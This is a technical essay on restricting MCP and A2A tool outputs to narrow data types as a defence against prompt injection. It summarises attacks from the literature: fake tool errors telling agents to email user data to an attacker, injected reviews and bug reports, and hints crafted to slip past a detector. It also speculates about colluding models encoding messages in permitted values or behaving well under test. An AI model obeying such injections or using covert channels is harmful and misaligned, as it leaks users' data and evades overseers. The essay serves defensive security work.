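`{"code": "OUT_OF_RANGE", "field": "departureDate", "earliest": "2025-08-09", "latest": "2026-08-08"}`

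Suppose the host and the server have agreed on a closed schema with eight codes, five field names, and 730 possible dates for each of two limits. The host rejects any error that doesn't fit the schema and uses the values to fill in a sentence that its own developer wrote. The schema allows 8 × 5 × 730 × 730 ≈ 21.3 million different errors, so each one can carry about 24.3 bits. The free-text version is 74 characters long, and a string of that length can carry 486 bits. MCP sets no maximum length.

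| | Free text | Code, field and range |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model correct a past date? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the server explain an unforeseen problem? | Yes | No |
| Can a hostile server ask for a passport number? | Yes | No |
| Can a hostile server give false dates? | Yes | Yes |

For this mistake, the typed error is arguably more useful. The text leaves out the last date the user can fly, and 08/08/2025 doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first. The typed version includes both date limits in an agreed format.

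Free text is better than error codes for problems that the schema's author didn't foresee. The airline might fly the route only on Tuesdays, or the user's passport might expire too soon. If the schema covered these problems with a code called `OTHER`, the model would have to guess at the problem or ask the user for help.

The typed error still gives a hostile server some control over the booking. The server could set both limits to the same day and push the user onto an expensive flight, or it could reject every call. But it couldn't use the error to tell the model to copy the user's passport number into another field.

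Neither MCP nor A2A has a standard format for this error. An MCP server could put the object in the result's structured content, but many clients would not show that to the model, and MCP tools can't declare a schema for errors. In A2A, `BadRequest` has no fields for an allowed range, so the dates would have to go in a free-text description or in the metadata strings of an `ErrorInfo` object. An A2A travel agent would probably report the problem in a status message instead, because the date is part of the user's task rather than the protocol request.

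### How error text affects recovery

Xu and Wu (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*. They took tasks from an existing tool-calling benchmark, made one call fail, and let the agent continue from the same point with different error texts. They tested 168 scenarios and five OpenAI models, with three attempts per combination. They counted an agent as recovered if it left every service in the correct state at the end of the turn.

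The table shows the average recovery rate across the five models. In the last three rows, the next step names the tool to call.

| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and correct next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Missing required field | 86% | 88% | 88% |
| Wrong tool | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| Nonexistent resource | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Expired credentials | 61% | 82% | 84% |
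| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 88% |

When the mistake was in the agent's own call, the error text hardly mattered. The model could usually find the mistake by rereading the call. This weakens the case for sending prose after a failed type check, at least for strong models. In Caldeira's bank-transfer demonstration, described earlier, the agent did stop after an uninformative error, but that was a single arranged case.

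The departure date error is a different kind of mistake, because the model's context includes the date it sent but may not include today's date. None of the seven failure types covers this, so the benefit of the explanation in MCP's example has not been measured.

The error text mattered much more when the cause of the error was outside the call. An accurate explanation could even do harm. After a rate-limit error, most agents tried again when told only that the operation had failed, but stopped when told about the limit. The experiment favored agents that tried again, because the repeated call always succeeded immediately, whereas a real service might have rejected it.

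Bad advice also reduced recovery. When the error for expired credentials included a terminal command for logging in, average recovery dropped from 82% to 45%. The agents had a login tool but no terminal. Recovery for GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model tested, dropped from 75% to 6%. Such advice is common in real servers. Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers and found that 949 recommended a next step. Half of those steps depended on something the server couldn't know, such as the caller's permissions or available tools.

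The most useful advice was the name of a tool, which doesn't require free text. If a server had 20 tools, an enum for the next tool to call would carry only 4.3 bits. The host would have to exclude dangerous tools, since a hostile server could otherwise recommend one that deletes files. For rate limits, the host's software could read a typed delay such as A2A's `RetryInfo`, wait, and repeat the call without involving the model. Xu and Wu tested only prose error messages, so their results don't show whether models would recover as well with typed errors.

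Where the host places an error can also affect recovery. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, comparing errors left in the tool's message with errors restated in a separate note or a new user turn. After a temporary fault reported in the tool's message, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. Software that changed how errors reached the model improved recovery from explicit errors on one benchmark, ToolMaze, but had no measurable effect on another. A host can make this kind of change without additional text from the server.

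### Instructions hidden in errors

After an error, an agent has to decide what to do next, so it may be more likely to follow an instruction. *VATS* (Patel and Pai, 2026) tested this idea with a code-search tool that returned false errors containing instructions to email the user's data to an attacker. The agent had an email tool and a system prompt instructing it to use its judgment after a failure.

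Patel and Pai first compared errors with successful results that contained the same instructions. On average, models followed the instructions in 16.7% of the successful results and 50% of the errors. This difference is weak evidence because each model received only three successful results and one error. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 followed the instructions in the error, but GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-Coder did not. Qwen3-Coder had followed them in two of the three successful results, so the error was less effective on that model.

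The researchers then varied the error's wording, its supposed cause and the position of the instruction, and made further changes to the most effective versions. At least one version worked on every model.

| Model | Versions of the error that worked |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 26 of 39 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 26 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 39 |

These numbers show that a persistent attacker can succeed, but not how often an ordinary injected error would work, because the search favored successful versions. GPT-5.5 flagged the instruction as suspicious in 44% of the cases where it complied.

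Two complete coding agents, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex, used two of the same models but never followed the attack's instructions, and both identified them as attempts to steal data. The agents had additional safeguards and their own search tools, so the failed tool wasn't essential to the task. Patel and Pai acknowledge that the agents might have been less resistant without an alternative.

Other benchmarks provide less evidence about error messages. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes false error messages that tell the agent to follow certain instructions to get its result. In one example, the agent complies and writes an attacker's login key to a file. However, the attacker had also put instructions in the tool's description, so the error message may not have been the only cause. Shaikh and Montaruli's study lists 25 attack classes, which include tool results but not errors as a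 separate class.

Patel and Pai recommend separating error codes from explanatory text, but they didn't test whether this reduces attacks. Xu and Wu tested a related measure to help models recover from errors. They had GPT-6 Luna remove advice from error messages before another model read them. This raised recovery from 45% to 82% when the advice was the unusable terminal command, and made little difference when the advice was correct. The filter removed the advice from 752 of 764 real messages, but left the rest of the text unchanged in only 548. Xu and Wu tested only well-meant messages, but a hostile server could write an error that also injects instructions into the filtering model.

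## Tests of agents limited to narrow data types

A prompt injection can compromise a model that filters untrusted text. Several research teams have assumed that it will, and have designed agents in which the model that reads the text has no tools and is restricted in what it can pass to the model that acts.

### A quarantined reader and a privileged actor

The software developer Simon Willison described the basic design in 2023 and called it the Dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools without ever seeing that text. If the quarantined model writes a summary, the host stores it in a variable. The privileged model can tell the host to show that variable to the user but can't read its contents.

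This prevents the privileged model from making any decision that depends on the text. For example, a model that has to fix a bug without reading the bug report can only guess where the bug is. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, which first appeared in 2025 as *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, loosens the rule by letting the quarantined model return numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer has vetted. The model can combine several of these in an object or a short list, which the paper calls a handoff. Constrained decoding keeps free text out of the handoff.

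### Three agents with typed handoffs

The researchers built an ordinary version and a typed version of three agents.

The shopping agent worked in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. The attacker wrote a review containing an instruction to leave the product's page. In the typed version, the quarantined model gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for relevance and one for how strongly the review supported the product. The privileged model saw only the median scores and the number of reviews.

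The calendar agent arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people, and the attacker asked it for private details from the user's calendar. The quarantined model turned each email thread into a list of one-hour slots in a given week, so each slot carried about 6 bits of information.

The bug-fixing agent worked on 180 real bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The attacker edited the bug report to include an instruction to create an unrelated file. The quarantined model returned one of 52 bug categories, one of three fix sizes, and a list of suspicious regions in the code. Each region consisted of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "region suspected to contain the bug". The host used the file number to look up the file's name in its own list.

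| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, typed | Successful attacks, ordinary | Successful attacks, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are expected from the design, so task completion rates are more informative. Restricting the agent to typed data didn't lower completion when the decision depended on a score or a time. In bug fixing, the typed agent completed about a third fewer tasks, because bug reports explain problems in ways that don't fit into categories and line numbers.

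The protection also covers only the text the researchers treated as untrusted. The privileged shopping model still read the rest of the product page, including the description, so a dishonest seller could have put an injection there. The bug-fixing model read the code itself, which can contain comments.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most tests of similar designs use AgentDojo, which simulates a bank, a travel service, the chat program Slack, and an office with email and files. The original benchmark has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, according to *AgentDojo* (2024), and later versions have more than 900 cases. Each case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask for a summary of unread emails while the attacker tries to make the agent send calendar events to an outside server.

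*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the injections appear where a stranger's text normally would, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks what the agent did, for example whether it transferred money. The main measures are the percentage of user tasks completed and the percentage of attacks that achieved their goal.

A low attack success rate is hard to interpret without the task completion rate. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested defenses on the banking tasks with a DeepSeek model. With no defense, 4.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 86.6% of tasks. A filter that limited the agent to the tools it seemed to need stopped every attack but cut task completion to 25.0%.

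Some cases are also faulty. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a bill-paying task that no agent could complete because the injection overwrites the bill. The benchmark's creators acknowledged that its original attacks were relatively simple. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks in which outsiders' instructions are sometimes helpful.

### CaMeL and FIDES

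CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted text:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. If a step needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it.
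4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a confidential report to an address in some meeting notes. An injection in the notes could change the address, but the policy can block the email if the new recipient isn't allowed to read the report. The address is an ordinary string, so CaMeL's protection relies on the fixed program and the records of where data came from, not on narrow types.

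FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. It hides untrusted data in variables, and the planner can query a quarantined model about them. The planner can also read a variable's contents directly, but then its later decisions count as untrusted and the policy may block consequential tool calls.

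FIDES policies can also depend on an answer's type, but Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo tests because most tasks didn't need it. They classified only about 20 of the 97 tasks as requiring the planner to see data before choosing its next step. The results therefore measure the effects of hiding and labeling data, and provide almost no evidence about narrow types.

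| Design, using GPT-4o | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack, average of the four applications |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% |
| Untrusted data always hidden in variables | 0 | 46.5% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 60.6% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50.0% |

Hiding the data was enough to stop every attack, but it also stopped many legitimate tasks. Letting the planner query and reveal variables recovered some of those tasks but allowed 21 attacks to succeed. The policy checks then blocked those attacks. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers checked by hand and judged harmless or misclassified.

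With GPT-4o and no policy checks, FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. With OpenAI's o1, a better model, the gap was only 6.3 points. Both models are now old, so the gap may be smaller today.

Results for CaMeL vary widely. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. But *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports 30.9% for CaMeL and 61.9% for an undefended agent, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL had fewer retries than usual in that test, which lowered its result from about 35%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 37.5% of banking tasks with policy checks on, about half as many as that paper's own system. A single figure for how much CaMeL reduces task completion is therefore misleading unless the model and policy are given with it.

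### Separating the effect of types

Isolation provides most of the security in these designs, and narrow types make the isolated agent more useful. Hu and colleagues tested a bug-fixing agent whose quarantined model couldn't send anything to the privileged one. No attack succeeded, but the agent fixed no bugs. The typed agent, using the same model, GPT-5.2, fixed 45.0% of the bugs in a different selection from the same benchmark.

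*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested isolation and formatting separately in an email agent. The researchers collected 649 injections that had worked on a single agent. When they split the agent so that the model reading the emails couldn't send any, only two injections still worked. Passing the content on as JSON stopped those two as well. JSON without the split was much less effective and let through 28.3% of the attacks that tried to steal data. The JSON included a free-text summary, so it structured the message without limiting it to narrow data types.

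In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a file, so the account number must come from untrusted text. A type check would accept both the real account number and an attacker's, while a strict policy on data labeled untrusted would refuse both. A company could keep a list of approved payees and let the quarantined model choose only from that list, but this wouldn't work for a new supplier.

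Labels are better for tracking text over time. In the calendar study, the host copies the meeting's description from an opaque variable into the user's calendar, which the privileged model can read. If the description contains an injection, the model could read it while arranging another meeting. The test wouldn't have detected this because it looked for leaks within a single email thread. A host could prevent it by storing an "untrusted" label with the description and hiding the text again when the model next reads the calendar.

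These tests also used simulated applications in which the researchers decided which text to trust. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, but an outside MCP server can put instructions in them. A host that used this design with MCP or A2A would also have to keep untrusted descriptions, error messages and metadata out of the privileged model's context.

### Short hints instead of types

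Hu and Jacob, who also worked on type-directed privilege separation, later tried replacing the types with very short messages. In Twin Agent, the quarantined model can see what the privileged model has done so far and sends it a hint about the next step. The bug-fixing version limits each hint to 100 characters, or about 657 bits in printable ASCII. A detector blocks suspicious hints.

Twin Agent relies on the observation that injections against the strongest models usually have to be long. It fixed 62.5% of 232 bugs, compared with 61.2% for the undefended agent, and the standard attacks never succeeded. On AgentDojo, with hints of up to 200 characters, it completed 62.9% of tasks and 0.1% of attacks succeeded. That average includes a large loss on the Slack tasks, where completion dropped from 90.5% to 66.7%.

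Hu and colleagues then designed an attack for Twin Agent itself. They used a model to search for hints that might lead the privileged model to do harm, and added instructions to the bug report telling the quarantined model to copy those hints. When they tested that step separately, the quarantined model copied the hints every time. In the full test, the detector let at least one malicious hint through in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the privileged model carried out the attack in 11 (4.7% of all tasks). When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never worked, so success seems to have depended partly on chance.

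Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more likely to succeed. Free text is clearly useful for this job, since the typed agent lost 23.3 percentage points compared with its own undefended version and Twin Agent lost none. But Twin Agent doesn't guarantee protection against attacks, so it seems a reasonable choice if a person reviews every code change and a poor one for an agent that can make payments on its own.

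### Tokens and engineering

Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent when hints were limited to 50 or 100 characters. The typed bug-fixing agent probably costs more, although the researchers don't report its token use. It explores the code once to produce the handoff, three times to write alternative plans and once more to fix the bug. A judge that has read the bug report also compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.

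Token use depends heavily on how often the planner runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version had a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's use, and the FIDES version 29.6 times, because FIDES sent the whole history to the planner at every step. CaMeL can still be slow because, according to *ToolFence* (2026), it has to write a program for each task, sometimes rewrite it after an error, and make extra calls to the quarantined model.

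Developers also have to decide what can pass between the models. The typed bug-fixing agent was developed on a separate set of 52 bugs, and its handoff took considerable testing to settle. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) proposes learning the format from harmless conversations between agents. One model converts an incoming message into that format, then ordinary code checks the types and vocabulary and replaces any free text with opaque identifiers. This would suit A2A, because the other agent could keep writing prose.

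CaMeL and FIDES need policies, and FIDES also needs labels on the data that each tool returns. Small mistakes in a policy can leave a gap in its protection. In *The Same Zero*, a check of message destinations looked for fields with names such as `recipient`, but AgentDojo's email tool used `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even CaMeL's restricted Python is hard to analyze, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

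### Summarizing and answering an email

A summary can't fit in an enum, but the privileged model may not need to read it. Costa and colleagues use the example of a user who wants a summary of three emails sent to them on Slack:

1. The planner requests the emails, and the host stores them in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarize the variable, and the host stores the summary in another one.
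3. The planner tells the host to send the second variable to the user.

An injection can't change the recipient, because the planner chose it without reading the emails. It can still change the summary, for example by making the quarantined model leave something out or return nothing. A policy that required trusted text in the message would prevent this, but it would also block every summary of an untrusted email. Costa and colleagues counted zero successful attacks, but they excluded attacks that only altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking private data, so the result doesn't show that every summary was accurate.

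Answering an email is harder if the answer requires private information. Suppose the supplier in the restaurant example asks why the restaurant hasn't paid an invoice. The quarantined model can't answer without the restaurant's accounts, but if it receives them along with the email, an injection could get it to include other suppliers' prices in the reply.

The restaurant could have the quarantined model return only a question type from a fixed list and an invoice number from that supplier's invoices. The privileged model would then look up the invoice and write the answer without reading the email. The calendar agent works similarly, with a separate model that writes replies from the proposed times. This is a good solution for common questions. If the supplier asks something that isn't on the list, the host can give the email to a person.

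### A limited answer can still be false

A narrow type limits which answers the quarantined model can give, but hostile text can still influence which one it returns. In another example from Costa and colleagues, the planner uses the quarantined model to check whether any of three emails requests a meeting, and creates a calendar event if the answer is yes. An attacker who gets the model to return yes controls only one bit, but that is enough to put a false meeting on the user's calendar. If the quarantined model also extracts the event's details, the attacker can choose those too.

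An attacker may not need to include an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews a scientific paper containing a sentence about how highly experts regard it. The praise biases the agent's score, which is still a valid number. The researchers argue that changing such irrelevant text should not change a decision, but an output schema can't enforce that.

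*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* excludes misleading content from its definition of prompt injection. Its attack success rate of 0% therefore means that no attacker got the agent to carry out a different task, but the data handed off could still have been false.

An attack built for Twin Agent controlled the quarantined model every time, so developers should assume that an attacker can choose any value the type allows. Letting untrusted text determine which of four folders an email goes into may be safe. If one of the choices deletes the email, the developer should require confirmation or remove that choice.

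Combining independent sources also helps. The shopping agent uses the median score, so an attacker who controls one of nine reviews can move the result only as far as a neighboring score, but an attacker who controls five can set it to any value. A bug report has only one source, so a false report can send the agent to the wrong file.

### Agents with aims of their own

Most of this research assumes that an attacker writes some of the text but doesn't control the models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this the field's standard assumption, and Costa and colleagues explicitly trust the language model. How far the results apply to an agent that pursues its own aims depends on where that agent is in the system.

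Limits to narrow data types also work well with an outside agent. If the supplier's agent sends deceptive messages, the restaurant can treat them as untrusted text and use its quarantined model to reduce them to a few values. This protects the restaurant as long as its own models aren't colluding with the supplier's.

A quarantined model with its own aims is somewhat more dangerous than one that an attacker has hijacked. The data type restricts both models' outputs equally, but a hijacked model usually serves the attacker for only one task. A model with lasting aims could behave well during testing or split a message across hundreds of handoffs.

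The results are weakest if the quarantined and privileged models share an aim, because they could use the permitted numbers as a code. In a project with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, one region in the bug-fixing handoff can carry about 34 bits. A handoff with five regions can carry about 177 bits, enough for 26 printable ASCII characters. The design allows the privileged model to send unlimited text to the quarantined one, so it could explain a code that way.

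A privileged model with its own aims could also misuse its tools without receiving any message. Only limits on its actions, such as the policy checks in CaMeL and FIDES, would help. Two studies of policy enforcement come closer to testing this. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts malicious tool calls directly, as if an attacker had already taken over the model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes a fully compromised model that tries every attack available to it, but excludes covert channels (hidden ways of sending information). A direct test of narrow types would give both models the same secret goal and measure how much information they exchanged through the permitted values.

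## Changes that would make the types bind

A company that runs an agent can add most of the missing limits itself, because its host controls what the model reads. Changing the protocols would extend those limits to hosts whose operators never think about them. Coverage, narrowness, enforcement and fixed meaning each need separate remedies, and a gap in any one can make the others ineffective.

### One route to the model

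A host can achieve coverage for a Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool by showing the model only validated structured content and discarding the text blocks. Asking servers to stop sending the duplicate text would work less well today, because more than half of the clients in *Structured Content vs Content* read only the text. *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, a post on Cursor's forum, reports that Cursor loses results that have no text. Gemini CLI keeps such results by copying the structured content into the empty text field.

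Few servers send structured content, but many return JSON as text. The host can parse that JSON, validate it against a schema the host's developer wrote, and discard the original text. For servers that return prose, the host needs a custom parser or a quarantined model to fill in the typed fields.

A host could instead keep both the text and the structured content and check that they match, but discarding the text is simpler. The host would have to parse both before comparing them, because the text isn't always an exact copy. According to *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey*, the official Go kit writes an identical copy of the structured content, the Python kit adds line breaks and indentation, and the TypeScript kit doesn't write a copy at all.

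Metadata needs the allow-list described earlier. The official Python and C# SDKs for Model Context Protocol define the reserved keys as constants. But some servers use metadata for the result itself. The same survey of the fields servers emit found that AntV's chart server puts the chart's specification in `_meta`. A host that removes unknown keys would lose the chart until someone reviewed that key and wrote a schema for it.

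Skills in the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) should have input and output schemas. Google Cloud's reference calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". Blocks' *IO Schema Reference (agent-card.json)*, however, says the platform rejects an Agent Card unless every JSON input has both a schema and an example, because its dashboard builds input forms from them. A schema full of unrestricted strings would apparently satisfy this rule.

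### The weather tool with narrower types

A closed version of the output schema for `get_weather_data`, the example in the MCP documentation, could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "conditions": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["clear", "partly_cloudy", "cloudy", "fog",
               "rain", "snow", "hail", "thunderstorm"]
    },
    "temperature": {
      "type": "number",
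      "minimum": -50, "maximum": 60, "multipleOf": 0.5
    },
    "humidity": {
      "type": "integer",
      "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100
    }
  },
  "required": ["conditions", "temperature", "humidity"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

| Field | Accepted values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| `conditions` | 8 | 3.0 |
| `temperature` | 221 | 7.8 |
| `humidity` | 101 | 6.7 |
| Whole reply | 178,568 | 17.4 |

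The documentation's sample reading (partly cloudy, 22.5°C, 65% humidity) still fits, but a reading from Vostok Station in Antarctica, where the temperature has dropped to −89.2°C, might not. Extending the range down to −90 would add only 0.4 bits, so an author can set generous ranges. The step size also affects reliability. Computers store 0.5 exactly but not 0.1, and dividing 0.3 by 0.1 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives slightly less than 3. With a step of 0.1, a validator that doesn't allow for this rounding error could reject a correct reading.

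The tool also needs a way to report failure without free text. Since SEP-2106, an output schema can offer alternatives at the top level, so the server's author could allow either a reading or one of eight error codes, such as `UNKNOWN_LOCATION`. The server would return the code as an ordinary result. This raises the number of possible replies to 178,576, which is still 17.4 bits. If the server reports a tool execution error anyway, the host can replace the error text with a fixed sentence.

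For protocol errors, the host can keep the numeric code and drop the message and data. The allow-list needs the eight current codes, plus the old code for a missing resource, which Model Context Protocol clients should still accept from older servers. If the host maps all other codes, including those that developers define, to "other error", the model can receive one of ten values, or 3.3 bits.

Allowing even one text block would undo the effect of these changes. A block of 200 printable ASCII characters carries about 1,314 bits, 75 times as much as the typed reply, and MCP allows much longer blocks. A metadata value of the same length would do the same if the host showed it to the model. In both cases, the validator would still accept the three weather fields.

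### Where to run the check

The Model Context Protocol could require clients to check results, which it now only recommends, and forbid them to show the model a result that fails its schema. Developers could still ignore these rules, but a conformance test could then include a server built to return invalid results and fail any client that passes them to the model.

The rule should also cover what the client does after validation fails. Validation error messages often include the rejected value, for example by saying that a string "is not one of" the permitted labels. If the host passes this message to its model, the model still receives the rejected text.

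The check can run in the server, the client, or a gateway, which is a separate program that relays messages between a company's agents and outside services.

| Place | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Catches honest mistakes and invalid arguments | A hostile server can skip it |
| Client | Can check exactly what the model is about to read | Every host has to do it correctly |
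| Gateway | Applies one policy to all of a company's agents | Can't control what a host later adds to the context |

The client's check is the most important protection against an outside server. A gateway is more useful against the company's own agents, because an agent that can edit its host's files may be able to turn off a check that runs there. A company worried about both threats should use a gateway as well as the client's check.

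A gateway has to read the message body as well as the HTTP headers. Servers have to check that the two agree, but a server cooperating with the client could skip that check and let the client name an approved tool in the header while calling another in the body.

Local MCP servers are another gap, because they exchange messages with the host through standard input and output instead of the network. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of August 2026 proposes using HTTP for this local traffic too. That would make it easier to reuse a gateway's code, but the host would still have to route local messages through it.

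Gateway products already offer some of these checks. *A2A v1 Schema Validation Policy* (2026), a release note for Omni Gateway, describes a policy that checks whether requests comply with A2A 1.0. This catches malformed requests but not a page of instructions in a text part, because that complies with A2A 1.0. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* describes a gateway that can reject requests that don't list particular extensions and can allow, remove or reject individual extensions in both directions. The check for missing extensions applies only to requests, so the client still has to check replies.

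Whichever program validates a message should pass on a new copy in one standard form:

1. Reject the message if it is too long or contains duplicate field names.
2. Parse it and validate the values against a stored schema.
3. Write a new message that contains only the declared fields, in a fixed order and with one format for numbers.
4. Forward and log the new message, and discard the original.

Without the rewriting step, a weather server could send another 2.6 bits through the order of its three fields alone. But rewriting can break a digital signature if it was computed over the exact original text. The gateway has to verify such a signature before it rewrites the message, and the receiver then has to trust the gateway.

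### Definitions that the sender can't change

The host's developer can write the definitions for the weather tool, for example that `temperature` means air temperature in degrees Celsius. If an operator prefers to review the server's own text, a size limit keeps the review manageable. Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* describes an agent registry that limits a server's whole tool specification to 10 kilobytes, which is at most about 1,700 English words.

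With a shared vocabulary, a third party does this work. *Semantic Definition Format (SDF) for Data and Interactions of Things* (Keränen, 2023) describes a draft standard that specialists can use to define the data that connected devices exchange. A definition covers an object's properties, actions and events, along with their data types. If a weather server used a published definition of outdoor temperature, it couldn't quietly change the unit by editing a description.

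Both parties also need to use the same version of the definitions. A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A* recommends putting a version number in an extension's web address and requires a new address for every breaking change. An agent that doesn't support the requested version must not switch to another one. But the extension's owner could edit the page without changing its address, so each party should keep its own copy.

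*Extension Manifest Convention*, a research proposal, would let ordinary software check the settings that an A2A agent declares for an extension. Each extension would publish a JSON Schema at a predictable address, so one validator could check the settings for every extension. The validator should use a reviewed copy of the schema, since fetching the latest version would let the extension's owner loosen the limits at any time.

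According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an A2A request without a version header is treated as version 0.3, not the latest version. A gateway that removes unfamiliar headers could therefore cause an agent to read a 1.0 message under the 0.3 rules.

### Limits on size and rate

The total information a server can send is the number of bits per message times the number of messages. The table applies this to the weather tool.

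| Policy | Bits per reply | Replies per hour | Bits per hour | Equivalent in ASCII characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 200-character text block per reply | 1,314 | 60 | 78,800 | 12,000 |
| Narrow schema | 17.4 | 60 | 1,047 | 159 |
| Narrow schema, at most one reply every ten minutes | 17.4 | 6 | 105 | 16 |
| The same, with rounded values | 11.0 | 6 | 66 | 10 |

For the last row, the host rounds temperature to the nearest 5 degrees and humidity to the nearest 10%. This leaves 8 × 23 × 11 = 2,024 possible replies, with enough detail to help a user choose a coat. Under the narrow schema without rounding, a server would need 15 replies to send a 256-bit encryption key. That would take 15 minutes at one reply a minute, or about two and a half hours at one every ten minutes.

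The host has to count these messages itself. MCP requires servers to limit how often clients call their tools, but that rule protects the server, and the operator of a hostile server has no reason to limit its messages. The host's limit also has to cover all locations together, because otherwise a model could query New York, Boston and Chicago in turn and receive a new reply each time. If the agent uses ten servers that cooperate, their totals also add up.

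A size limit is a useful first check. The longest valid weather reading is 65 characters in compact JSON, so a host could allow 1,000 characters for the whole message, including the protocol's own fields, and reject anything longer before parsing it. This protects against extremely long numbers and long runs of spaces, but a 1,000-character limit is far too loose to be the only check.

### What operators can change now

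Most of the remedies work today for one company or for two companies that agree on them. New specifications would make them standard.

| Remedy | Available today | With a new specification |
|---|---|---|
| Keep text blocks and unknown metadata from the model | In any host whose developer chooses to do it | In every host that follows the protocol |
| Narrow MCP results | Through the server's schema or the host's own | Through a rule that output schemas must be closed |
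| Typed tool errors | As alternatives in an output schema | Through a separate error schema for each tool |
| Mandatory validation | In each company's hosts and gateways | Through a requirement with a conformance test |
| Typed A2A messages | Through a required extension | Through schemas for each skill in the Agent Card |

The A2A extension rules already support strict messages. A2A Protocol describes "profile" extensions, which can require every message to use data parts that fit a particular schema. In the restaurant example, the supplier and the restaurant could use one like this:

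1. The supplier publishes the schemas for orders and replies at an address ending in `/orders/v1`.
2. Its Agent Card lists this extension as required.
3. The restaurant's client names the extension in a request header and sends the order as a data part.
4. The supplier's software rejects any request that doesn't name the extension or doesn't fit the schema.
5. The restaurant's host checks the reply in the same way.

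The extension also needs to cover artifacts, since a rule about messages alone would leave finished work unrestricted.

An extension can't add fields to A2A's core structures or new values to its fixed lists, so the supplier can't add an `outputSchema` field to a skill. The supplier can list the schemas in the extension's own settings on the Agent Card, but a client that doesn't support the extension can't interpret them.

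A2A Protocol also warns that a required extension creates a hard dependency for every client. A new customer whose A2A agent doesn't support the extension couldn't place an order. The supplier could give new customers a separate address for free-text inquiries and have a person read them.

### The MCP roadmap and release cycle

In the August 2026 roadmap for Model Context Protocol, the maintainers acknowledge that returning both `content` and `structuredContent` has confused developers and led clients to behave differently from one another, and they plan to redesign tool results. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists better result types among the ideas that were only on the horizon in March and have since become priorities.

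The redesign could strengthen or weaken output schemas. They would limit much more than they do now if the protocol gave models only the validated structured content. SEP-2200 would have the opposite effect, because models would read the text instead. According to the post on Cursor's forum, the maintainers deferred SEP-2200 in May 2026. The roadmap cites the proposal as evidence of confusion and doesn't commit to either design.

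Other plans in the roadmap would affect the four conditions as follows:

| Plan | Possible benefit | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent error handling | Programs could act on more error codes | None of the details require typed explanations |
| Progressive discovery of tools | The model would read fewer descriptions | A server could send new descriptions in the middle of a task |
| Events that servers start | Clients would check for updates less often | Servers could choose when and how often to send messages |
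| Version tags for tool results | Hosts could reuse earlier results | Each tag could be another opaque string |

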